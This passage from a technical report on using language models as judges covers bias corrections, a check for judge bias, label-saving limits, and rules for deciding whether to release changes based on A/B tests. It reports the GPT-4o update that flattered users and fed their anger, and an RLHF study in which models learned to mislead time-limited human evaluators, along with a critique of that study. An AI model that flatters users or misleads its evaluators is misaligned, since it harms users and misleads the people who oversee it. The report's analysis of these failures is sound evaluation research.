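For Mistral Large in biology, this is −12.7 / 0.38, or about −33 points. When J is positive, dividing by it doesn't change the sign, so a shared correction keeps the judge's ranking. Switching to PPI++ doesn't help if only one system has labels. Fiedler shows that the weight λ must then equal 1/J for the estimate to be unbiased, which turns PPI++ into the Rogan-Gladen formula.

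Dividing by J makes sense when a real difference in accuracy caused the gap in pass rates, because the judge has shrunk that difference by a factor of J. But part of the gap may come from the judge treating the systems differently. That part is

D = p_A(Se_A − Se_B) − (1 − p_A)(Sp_A − Sp_B)

which is the bracket from the formula that explained how unequal accuracy reverses a ranking. It was never shrunk, so dividing by J inflates it. If D is −3 points, system A's corrected accuracy is too low by 3.3 points when J is 0.9, by 6 when it is 0.5 and by 15 when it is 0.2.

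A small J also makes it easier for bias to change the raw ranking. The raw gap equals J times the true gap, plus D. A bias of 4.5 points cancels a true lead of 5 points when J is 0.9, but a bias of 1 point is enough when J is 0.2.

In Fiedler's simulations, the true gap was 5 points and system A's J was 0.3. The shared correction became steadily more biased as system B's J rose above A's, and by the time the difference between them reached 0.3, it did worse than the raw verdicts. The PPI++ intervals contained the true gap about as often as they should across all these differences.

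### Mathematics, where the systems were nearly tied

The mathematics results show that relying on J alone can mislead. Gemma 3 led by only 0.3 points. Both judges had a moderate J for both systems, and the intervals for the difference in J included zero (−0.25 to 0.02 for Mistral Large, −0.14 to 0.08 for Gemma 4), so a team would probably have applied the shared correction. That correction put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with Mistral Large and by 5.7 with Gemma 4, and both intervals excluded zero. PPI++ gave gaps of less than a point, with intervals too wide to identify a winner.

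A difference in J misses some of the bias because it adds the differences in sensitivity and specificity, which can cancel out. If the judge is 5 points more sensitive to A's answers and 5 points less specific, J is the same for both systems, but A's pass rate is 5 points too high whatever its accuracy. A similar case occurred in engineering, another of Fiedler's subjects, where Mistral Large was 5.5 points more sensitive to Gemma 3's answers than to Qwen's and 15.9 points less specific. The interval for the difference in J included zero, yet D was about 12 points. Gemma 3's true lead was 1.2 points, but the lead was 9.3 points in the raw verdicts and 20.8 after the shared correction.

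In law, Mistral Large passed 72 percent of Gemma 3's answers and 70 percent of Qwen's, although only 33 and 31 percent were correct. The raw gap of 2.5 points almost matched the true gap of 2.6. With a J below 0.2, the raw gap should have been less than half a point, so Fiedler rightly treats the match as luck.

### The check

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between them. Adding D to the check covers the cases that J misses.

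1. Draw a random sample of prompts and label both systems' answers to them.
2. Compute sensitivity, specificity and J for each system, with intervals from resampling whole prompts. If the interval for a system's J includes zero, rely on the labels for that system. A J below about 0.45 adds little anyway. For a system that is right half the time and a judge equally accurate on both kinds of answer, it corresponds to a ρ² of 0.2, the level below which Arawjo advises against using a judge.
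3. Compare the two values of J. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, don't use one system's error rates to correct the other.
4. Compute D and its interval, even if the values of J look alike.
5. Compare D with the raw gap in pass rates. If D could plausibly be as large as the gap and in the same direction, the judge may have produced the whole lead, and the raw verdicts do not establish an order.
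6. Unless D is clearly small compared with the gap, use PPI++ with each system's own labels. Name a winner only if the interval for the corrected difference excludes zero.

The fifth step would have flagged the mathematics comparison. The published error rates give a D of about −3 points for Mistral Large, with an interval of roughly −7 to 2. The raw gap was −4.6.

Passing the check does not prove that the order is right. An interval that includes zero may just be wide. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are both near 0.85 and half the answers are correct, estimating the difference in J to within 0.05 takes about 1,600 labels per system, assuming the judge's errors on the two systems are unrelated. The result also applies only to the system versions and kinds of prompt that the team labelled. The check can't detect a flaw in the labels, such as an answer key that ignores the reasoning.

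A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that a judge ranks systems correctly. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge with an agreement rate of r can overstate or understate a system's accuracy by up to 1 − r. Agreement alone therefore guarantees the order of two systems only when their true accuracies differ by more than 2(1 − r). At 95 percent agreement, they must differ by more than 10 percentage points. If they differ by 1 point, agreement must exceed 99.5 percent to guarantee the order.

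### How many labels a judge can save

If every system needs its own labels, the judge is useful only insofar as it reduces the number needed. Dorner and colleagues prove that when a judge's verdicts are correct no more often than the answers of the system it grades, no unbiased correction can reduce that number by more than half.

Their argument has two parts. First, the limit described for numeric scores applies to verdicts too. If ρ is the correlation between verdict and label for one system, m labels plus unlimited verdicts are worth at most

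m / (1 − ρ²)

labels. PPI++ reaches this limit, and they prove that no other unbiased method can beat it.

The second part shows that ρ² is at most one half for such a judge. There is a quick way to see why. Someone who accepted every answer unread would agree with the truth as often as the system is right. A judge that does no better must be wrong in at least half of its rejections, since otherwise those rejections would have put it ahead. At best, then, everything it accepts is correct and exactly half of what it rejects is correct. If it rejects a share w of the answers, that gives

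ρ² = (1 − w) / (2 − w)

which is always below one half. For example, take a system that is right 90 percent of the time and a judge that rejects 20 percent of its answers, half of them wrongly. The judge's agreement is also 90 percent, and ρ² is 0.44. With unlimited verdicts, 100 labels are worth at most 180.

Most judges fall well short of the limit. Mistral Large agreed with the answer key on only 67 percent of Gemma 3's biology answers, and its ρ² was about 0.007. With a ρ² that low, adding unlimited judge verdicts to 100 labels would have helped less than adding one more label.

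The theorem has several conditions:

- The labels are a random sample, and the correction uses only verdicts and labels, not the content of the prompts.
- The correction is unbiased.
- The judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the system is right. By symmetry, the limit also applies to a system that is mostly wrong if the judge does no better than someone who rejects everything.
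- The aim is to estimate one system's accuracy. For the gap between two systems, Dorner and colleagues derive the best weights but prove no such limit.

A more accurate judge can save more labels. If it makes only a fraction ε as many errors as the system, each label can be worth up to 2/ε labels instead of 2. A judge that makes half as many errors as the system could therefore, in principle, make 100 labels worth 400.

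In experiments on the knowledge benchmark MMLU, the researchers used one model's answers to grade another's. With these verdicts added, each ground-truth label was worth less than two labels used alone, except when a leading model of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's confidence instead of a yes-or-no verdict helped, but the gain stayed below a factor of two for systems near the judge's level. The models are old, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models are used.

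This limit matters most for the strongest models, because a newly released one may be better than every available judge. If ranking such models would take 1,000 labels each without a judge, a team should expect to need at least 500 each with one. The limit depends on how accurately the judge grades, not on how well it could answer the questions itself. A judge that has a verified reference answer, or that can run the code it grades, may be right more often than a far more capable system, and then the limit does not apply.

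Without such help, a judge that is weaker than the systems it grades can rank them in reverse order. Dorner and colleagues give an example with yes-or-no questions, in which the judge's own answers are the answer key and every system is right wherever the judge is. If the judge gets 70 of 100 questions right, a system that gets 80 right matches it on those 70 and on the 20 that both get wrong, and scores 90. A system that gets 90 right scores 80, because the 20 questions it gets right and the judge gets wrong are marked as errors.

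### When the judge's error rates are known within limits

The theorem covers only unbiased corrections, so a method that accepts a little bias can do better. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. They estimate the system's accuracy and the judge's two error rates together by finding the values that make the observed labels and verdicts most likely, while keeping the error rates within limits.

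The limits come from the same labels. For example, if the judge caught 32 of 40 wrong answers, the method keeps the judge's specificity between about 0.71 and 0.86, a 75 percent credible interval. With few labels, the interval is too wide to constrain the specificity much, but it narrows as labels are added. A stratified version groups the outputs by the judge's confidence and sets separate limits for each group.

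Shen and colleagues show how much a team would gain from knowing the error rates exactly. With ρ² at 0.4, 100 labels and 10,000 further verdicts would then be worth about 4,100 labels, compared with 166 when the error rates have to be estimated. But if the assumed rates are wrong, collecting more verdicts doesn't remove the resulting bias, so the unconstrained estimate is better with enough data.

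The measured gains are much smaller than that ideal. On two datasets of toxic comments and unsafe replies, the basic method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9 percent, which is the reduction you would get from collecting roughly 10 percent more labels. The stratified version lowered it by up to about 30 percent, equivalent to roughly 40 percent more labels, and the gains were largest when labels were scarce.

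These results only partly answer Dorner and colleagues. The systems under test were small or old (Qwen2.5 0.5B and Alpaca 7B) and the judges were larger models, so the experiments do not cover a system that is better than its judge. Shen and colleagues measured the error in one system's failure rate and did not rank systems. The method allows some bias in each estimate, and because that bias can differ between systems, it could put two close competitors in the wrong order. It is safer for tracking one system's failure rate with few labels than for choosing between two systems a point or two apart.

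## Releasing changes when the true outcome is user behaviour

For many products, the outcome that matters is something users do after a release, such as solving a problem without calling support. Nobody can label that by reading an output, so teams measure it with an *A/B test*, which randomly gives some users the old version and others the new one, then compares the results. These tests take time and expose users to bad changes, so teams want to know when a judge's score is enough to release a change without one. Even a judge's perfect agreement with human raters doesn't show that its score is enough, because the raters may be wrong about what users will do or what will help them.

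### Higher ratings without better outcomes

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the offline evaluations generally looked good and that users seemed to like the update in small A/B tests, which track thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because users had responded well.

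The update also added those thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to the training rewards. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The case shows that an A/B test can have the same weakness as a judge, because users' immediate approval was itself a surrogate and went up when the model got worse for them. OpenAI does not say how many of its offline evaluations used a language model as the judge, so the case is not a clear example of a judge failing.

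In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to produce this kind of gap under controlled conditions. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people are predicted to approve of. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Paid evaluators had three minutes to check an answer or ten to check a program. Training made evaluators more likely to approve the models' output but barely improved its correctness.

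| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward learned from ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, reward learned from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a follow-up by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports serious problems with the training. It found that the code cut each passage to 482 tokens (word fragments), when the average passage had about 5,000. In 86 to 88 percent of cases, the shortened passage no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the passage, so they could reward a persuasive argument but could not check whether it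 was true. For the programming task, the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full passages and a newer model, and training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain in the other two settings. The original researchers replied that they limited the information deliberately, because human evaluators often have limited information too. The human results still show that approval can rise without correctness improving. But they are poor evidence that ordinary RLHF causes this, because the model had little chance to learn to answer correctly.

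### Four levels of validity

Schultzberg separates four things that people may mean when they call a judge valid.

| Level | What has to match | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Single output | The judge's verdict and a person's label for the same output | Agreement or kappa |
| Ranking of systems | The judge's ranking of several systems and people's ranking of them | Kendall's tau with a leaderboard |
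| Individual user | A user's score and the same user's outcome, within one A/B test | Scores and outcomes measured on the same users |
| Effect of a change | The shift in judge score and the shift in user outcome, across many changes | A log of past changes with both effects |

A release decision depends on the last row. The team knows how much a change moved the judge score (the *judge effect*) and wants to know how much it will move the user outcome (the *online effect*).

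Validity for individual users sounds close to this, and medicine has a well-known test for it. Prentice's criterion, from 1989, requires that a treatment affect the outcome only through the surrogate. If T is 1 for users of the new version and 0 for users of the old one, the criterion is

P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

For a score to serve as a surrogate for the outcome, the version a user had must give no further information about the outcome once you know that user's score. The version must also affect both the score and the outcome, and the score must predict the outcome.

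Schultzberg proves that a judge can meet this criterion in every A/B test and still be useless for release decisions. The proof uses four equally likely kinds of change:

| Judge effect | Outcome gained per point of score | Online effect |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Within each row, the score accounts for the whole online effect. But a team that sees a judge effect of +1 or +2 still has a 50 percent chance of releasing something harmful. This could happen if the score rises with conversation length. Users might talk longer after one change because they are getting more done, and after another because they are stuck.

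Conversely, the judge effect can predict the online effect perfectly even when Prentice's criterion fails. Suppose every change moves the average score and the average outcome by the same amount, but within each version, users' scores and outcomes vary independently. If a change raises both averages from 0 to 1, a user who scores 0.5 has an expected outcome of 1 on the new version and 0 on the old one.

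Most teams couldn't check Prentice's criterion. The judge usually scores answers to a fixed set of test tasks, while the A/B test measures live users, so no user has both a judge score and an outcome. However, a team can measure how a past change affected both judge scores and user behaviour.

### Deciding whether to release, test or drop a change

Schultzberg's release rule learns from those past changes. The example is an invented customer support agent, and the judge checks whether a sample of its replies resolve the ticket correctly under company policy. The online outcome is the share of tickets resolved without a handoff to a human or another contact within seven days.

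1. **Collect past changes of one kind.** For each, record the judge effect, the online effect from an A/B test, and both standard errors. The example has 200 changes.
2. **Remove the sampling noise.** Noise makes both sets of effects look more spread out than they are. If the errors in the two measurements are unrelated, subtracting the average squared standard error from each variance gives an estimate of the true spread, and the covariance needs no correction.
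3. **Estimate the risk for the new change.** From the corrected figures, calculate the chance that a change with this judge effect has an online effect of zero or less.
4. **Decide.** Release the change if that chance is within an agreed limit, such as 10 percent. Drop it if the chance of a positive online effect is within the limit. Otherwise, run an A/B test.

The noise correction makes a large difference. In the example, the true judge effects have a variance of 4 and a standard error of 1 point, so their measured variance is 5. The true online effects have a variance of 0.09 and a standard error of 0.3 points, so their measured variance is 0.18. The true squared correlation is 0.6, but the raw log would show

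0.6 × (4/5) × (0.09/0.18) = 0.24

A team that skipped this step would badly underrate its judge.

For the risk, Schultzberg assumes that the true effects follow a bivariate normal distribution. Write μ_S and μ_Y for the average judge and online effects, V_S and V_Y for their true variances, C for their covariance and σ² for the squared standard error of the new judge effect. If the judge effect comes out at x, the online effect has the following mean and variance:

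m(x) = μ_Y + C(x − μ_S) / (V_S + σ²)

v = V_Y − C² / (V_S + σ²)

The chance of an online effect of zero or less is Φ(−m(x)/√v), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. In the example, past changes moved the judge score by 0.5 points and the outcome by 0.05 points on average, and C is about 0.46. This gives the following decisions at a risk limit of 10 percent:

| Measured judge effect (points) | Expected online effect (points) | Chance that the online effect is zero or negative | Decision |
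|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −0.37 | 96% | Drop |
| 0 | 0.00 | 49% | Test |
| +1 | +0.10 | 33% | Test |
| +2 | +0.19 | 19% | Test |
| +3 | +0.28 | 9.6% | Release |
| +4 | +0.38 | 4% | Release |

The exact thresholds are +2.94 points for releasing a change and −3.02 for dropping it. A one-point gain on the judge, which many teams would ship, has a one-in-three chance of either not helping users or harming them. This is the risk even with a decent judge, since the true effects correlate at 0.77 here.

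Stronger relationships save more A/B tests, but even a very strong one does not replace most of them:

| Squared correlation of true effects | Release threshold | Released | Dropped | Sent to an A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +4.84 | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97% |
| 0.6 | +2.94 | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 0.9 | +1.85 | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

The team can also lower the release threshold by scoring more tasks, which makes the estimate of the judge effect more precise. In the example, halving the standard error lowers the threshold from 2.94 to 2.36 points.

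These figures assume that the team knows the true averages and variances. In practice it has to estimate them from a log of past changes, and few teams have A/B-tested even 100 changes of the same kind. A short log can give a rule that is too lenient. In Schultzberg's simulations with a 5 percent limit, the share of released changes that were not improvements averaged about 3 percent, but it exceeded the limit for 20 percent of the logs with 100 changes, 13 percent of those with 200 and 6 percent of those with 400.

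### Headlines and web pages

Schultzberg also tried the rule on real data from 183 tests in which Upworthy, a media site, had compared alternative headlines on its readers. GPT-4o-mini rated each headline five times, from 0 to 100, on how clearly it told readers what they would get, without withholding the point to force a click. The online outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

After the noise correction, the squared correlation between judge effects and online effects was only 0.023. Both effects had been measured fairly precisely, so noise does not explain the weak correlation. At a 10 percent limit, a headline would have needed a judge effect of 134 points to qualify for release, but the largest possible gain was 100, so every change went to an A/B test.

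This was the right decision, but the test was an easy one, because the judge rated informativeness while the outcome was clicks, and a headline that withholds information may well attract more of them. We can therefore infer little from the result about a judge asked to predict clicks. The 183 tests also cover ten kinds of headline change, with only 9 to 27 tests of each, which is too few to tell whether the judge works for any particular kind.

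A judge that had to predict the outcome directly did not do much better. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) showed Gemini 3 Flash screenshots of both versions of the web page in each of 330 real A/B tests and asked which version had won. Its kappa with the recorded winners was 0.14 overall and 0.11 (interval −0.05 to 0.26) on the 150 tests with a statistically significant winner. The largely negative result is more credible because Dooskin's company, Squoosh, sells this kind of prediction.

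Fifteen human experts who tried the same task agreed fairly well (kappa 0.53) but predicted the winners no better than chance. A judge that reproduced their verdicts perfectly would have done no better.

The judge did better when Dooskin counted only tests on which the judge's repeated votes clearly favoured one version. That left about half of the tests, with a kappa of 0.31 on those with significant winners. But Dooskin had tried four cutoffs, and a follow-up on new tests used the strictest, unanimous votes. Of the 33 unanimous verdicts, 76 percent were right, while always picking the new version would have been right 94 percent of the time. On the 31 tests that an earlier run had also decided unanimously, both runs gave the same answer every time, so the judge's consistency did not indicate that it was right.

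### Cases where the offline result held up

Other teams have reported better results. In *PRECISE*, Divekar and Majumder (2026) evaluated a shopping search service in India, where many customers type Hindi words in Latin script. The researchers tested two ways of rewriting queries with a language model. Version 1 translated the queries and corrected errors. Version 2 also kept culturally specific terms such as "kurti". Experts spent two hours labelling the results of 100 queries, and Claude 3 Sonnet judged those of another 8,400. The researchers combined the expert labels and Claude's judgments using a form of PPI++, the weighted correction this report describes for verdicts, adapted to search rankings.

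The figures below are estimates of the share of relevant products among the top four results, with partial matches in the human labels counted as irrelevant. Divekar and Majumder disguised the true levels, so only the differences within a row are meaningful.

| | Current search | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 82.0% | 84.0% | 84.3% |
| Labels alone | 61.1% | 65.7% | 63.6% |
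| Labels and judge combined | 55.3% | 60.3% | 59.4% |
| Change in daily sales in the A/B test | – | +4.07% | +1.74% |

The judge's scores alone were slightly higher for version 2. The corrected estimate was higher for version 1, and the A/B test confirmed that order. According to Divekar (2026) in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, the correction restored the ability to tell the versions apart.

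The full results support a weaker conclusion. Divekar and Majumder estimated relevance for the top one, two and four results, counting partial matches once as relevant and once as irrelevant, which gave six comparisons. The corrected estimates put version 1 ahead in three of them, while the 100 labels alone put it ahead in all six. The judge's scores therefore didn't help to choose between the two versions. Version 2 also had an extra rule-based correction step in the A/B test, so users saw a slightly different system from the one the labels described. The evidence is stronger that both versions beat the current search, as every offline method, including the uncorrected judge, had predicted.

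A separate test on public shopping data shows how much precision the judge might add. With 30 labelled queries, adding Claude 3 Sonnet's scores cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 points, about what 48 labels would give without the judge. But elsewhere in the full paper, the standard error for the same sample sizes is 4.45, which would mean the judge added no precision.

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports a closer link between judge scores and user outcomes at the bank Nubank. The team used judges to score real and simulated conversations, then ran A/B tests of support agents in five areas. Customer satisfaction rose in all five. For card delivery, offline scores correlated strongly with online outcomes. Compared with earlier versions of the agent, the net promoter score (based on how likely customers are to recommend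 the service) rose by 37 points, and the share of cases resolved without a human rose by 29 points. Passing more hard cases to people does not explain these gains, because it would have lowered the share resolved without a human.

However, Nubank promoted a version to an A/B test only if its offline judge scores were stable or better. The correlation therefore covers only versions that passed this check, and nobody learned how users would have responded to the rest.

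### Which past changes to learn from

That kind of filtering can make a judge look much better than it is. Suppose the true judge effects and online effects each have a variance of 1, measurement noise adds 0.5 to each, and the true squared correlation is 0.6. A team runs A/B tests only on changes with above-average judge effects. This selection reduces the measured variance of the judge effects from 1.5 to about 0.55. Subtracting the 0.5 for noise leaves 0.05, and the formula gives a squared correlation of about 2.4, which is impossible. Schultzberg's method adjusts impossible results to the nearest possible ones, so it would report a correlation of 1. A different estimation method can correct for the selection, but only if the team knows what the old filter was.

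Pooling different kinds of change can also create a correlation that doesn't exist within any one kind. Suppose judge effects and online effects are uncorrelated within prompt edits and within model swaps, and each has a variance of 1 within each group. Prompt edits average −3 on both measures and model swaps average +3. With equal numbers of each in the log, the covariance is 9 and each variance is 10, so the squared correlation is 0.81. Judge scores would still be no help in picking out the good prompt edits, because the correlation comes entirely from the difference between the two groups. Schultzberg considers validation across models of very different ability the extreme case of this mistake.

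In a less extreme simulation, the squared correlation was 0.72 for the first kind of change and 0.02 for the second. A rule fitted to the mixed log with a 5 percent limit released about a tenth of the changes of the second kind, and 10.6 percent of those released were not improvements. A rule fitted to the second kind alone would have required a gain of 13.5 points and sent every change to an A/B test.

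A team should therefore define the kinds of change before it looks at the correlations. It can then check whether the relationship between judge effects and online effects has the same slope for each kind. This check doesn't help if the team can't tell which changes follow a different relationship. When an unidentified fifth of changes followed a weaker relationship, the estimated correlation was accurate, but 26 percent of released changes were not improvements, above the limit of 10 percent.

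One way to build a log is to score the conversations from past A/B tests. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* recommends this as a check on whether the version the judge preferred also did better with users. But if the judge scores the same sessions that supply the user outcomes, a lucky sample can raise both estimated effects, while the noise correction assumes that their errors are unrelated. In Schultzberg's simulations, a correlation of 0.3 between the errors raised the estimated squared correlation from about 0.6 to 0.86 and the share of releases that were not improvements from 5.2 to 9.6 percent. Scoring sessions other than those used to measure the outcome reduces the problem.

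Judge bias needs a separate check with human labels on outputs from both versions, as described for right-or-wrong verdicts.

### Random audits after release

Once a team starts using the rule, it stops running A/B tests on the changes it releases, so it has no data that would reveal if large judge effects stopped predicting better outcomes. Schultzberg proves that any share of the released changes, from none to all, could be harmful without altering the data from the A/B tests the team still runs.

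The remedy is to run A/B tests on a random share of the changes that qualify for release anyway. These audits need not delay releases, because the team can release each change and keep a small group of users on the old version. In the support agent example, audited changes should improve the outcome by 0.38 points on average, and a clearly lower figure means the rule no longer works. The audited changes have to be chosen at random for the same reason as the labelled outputs.

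Schultzberg simulated a case in which developers learn to please the judge. From the seventh period on, judge gains beyond 2 points reduce the user outcome. The rule releases about 19 of the 150 candidate changes in each period. Without audits, 31 percent of these releases were not improvements, although the limit was 10 percent. Monitoring the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7 percent of runs. Auditing 40 percent of releases, or about eight per period, detected it in 96 percent of runs, typically three or four periods after it began.

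Checking the judge against human raters can't replace these audits. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix uses judges to approve short explanations of why it recommends a title. During tests, people rate about 300 explanations a week, and Netflix retunes the judges if their agreement with the raters falls too far. This would catch a judge that no longer agrees with the raters, but not explanations that both score highly and that no longer help viewers.

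Netflix ran a five-week A/B test in which viewers who saw explanations watched more titles that were new to them and more often found something to play. But the test compared approved explanations with no explanations. To learn whether a higher judge score predicts a better result for viewers, Netflix would have to compare explanations that the judges had rated differently.
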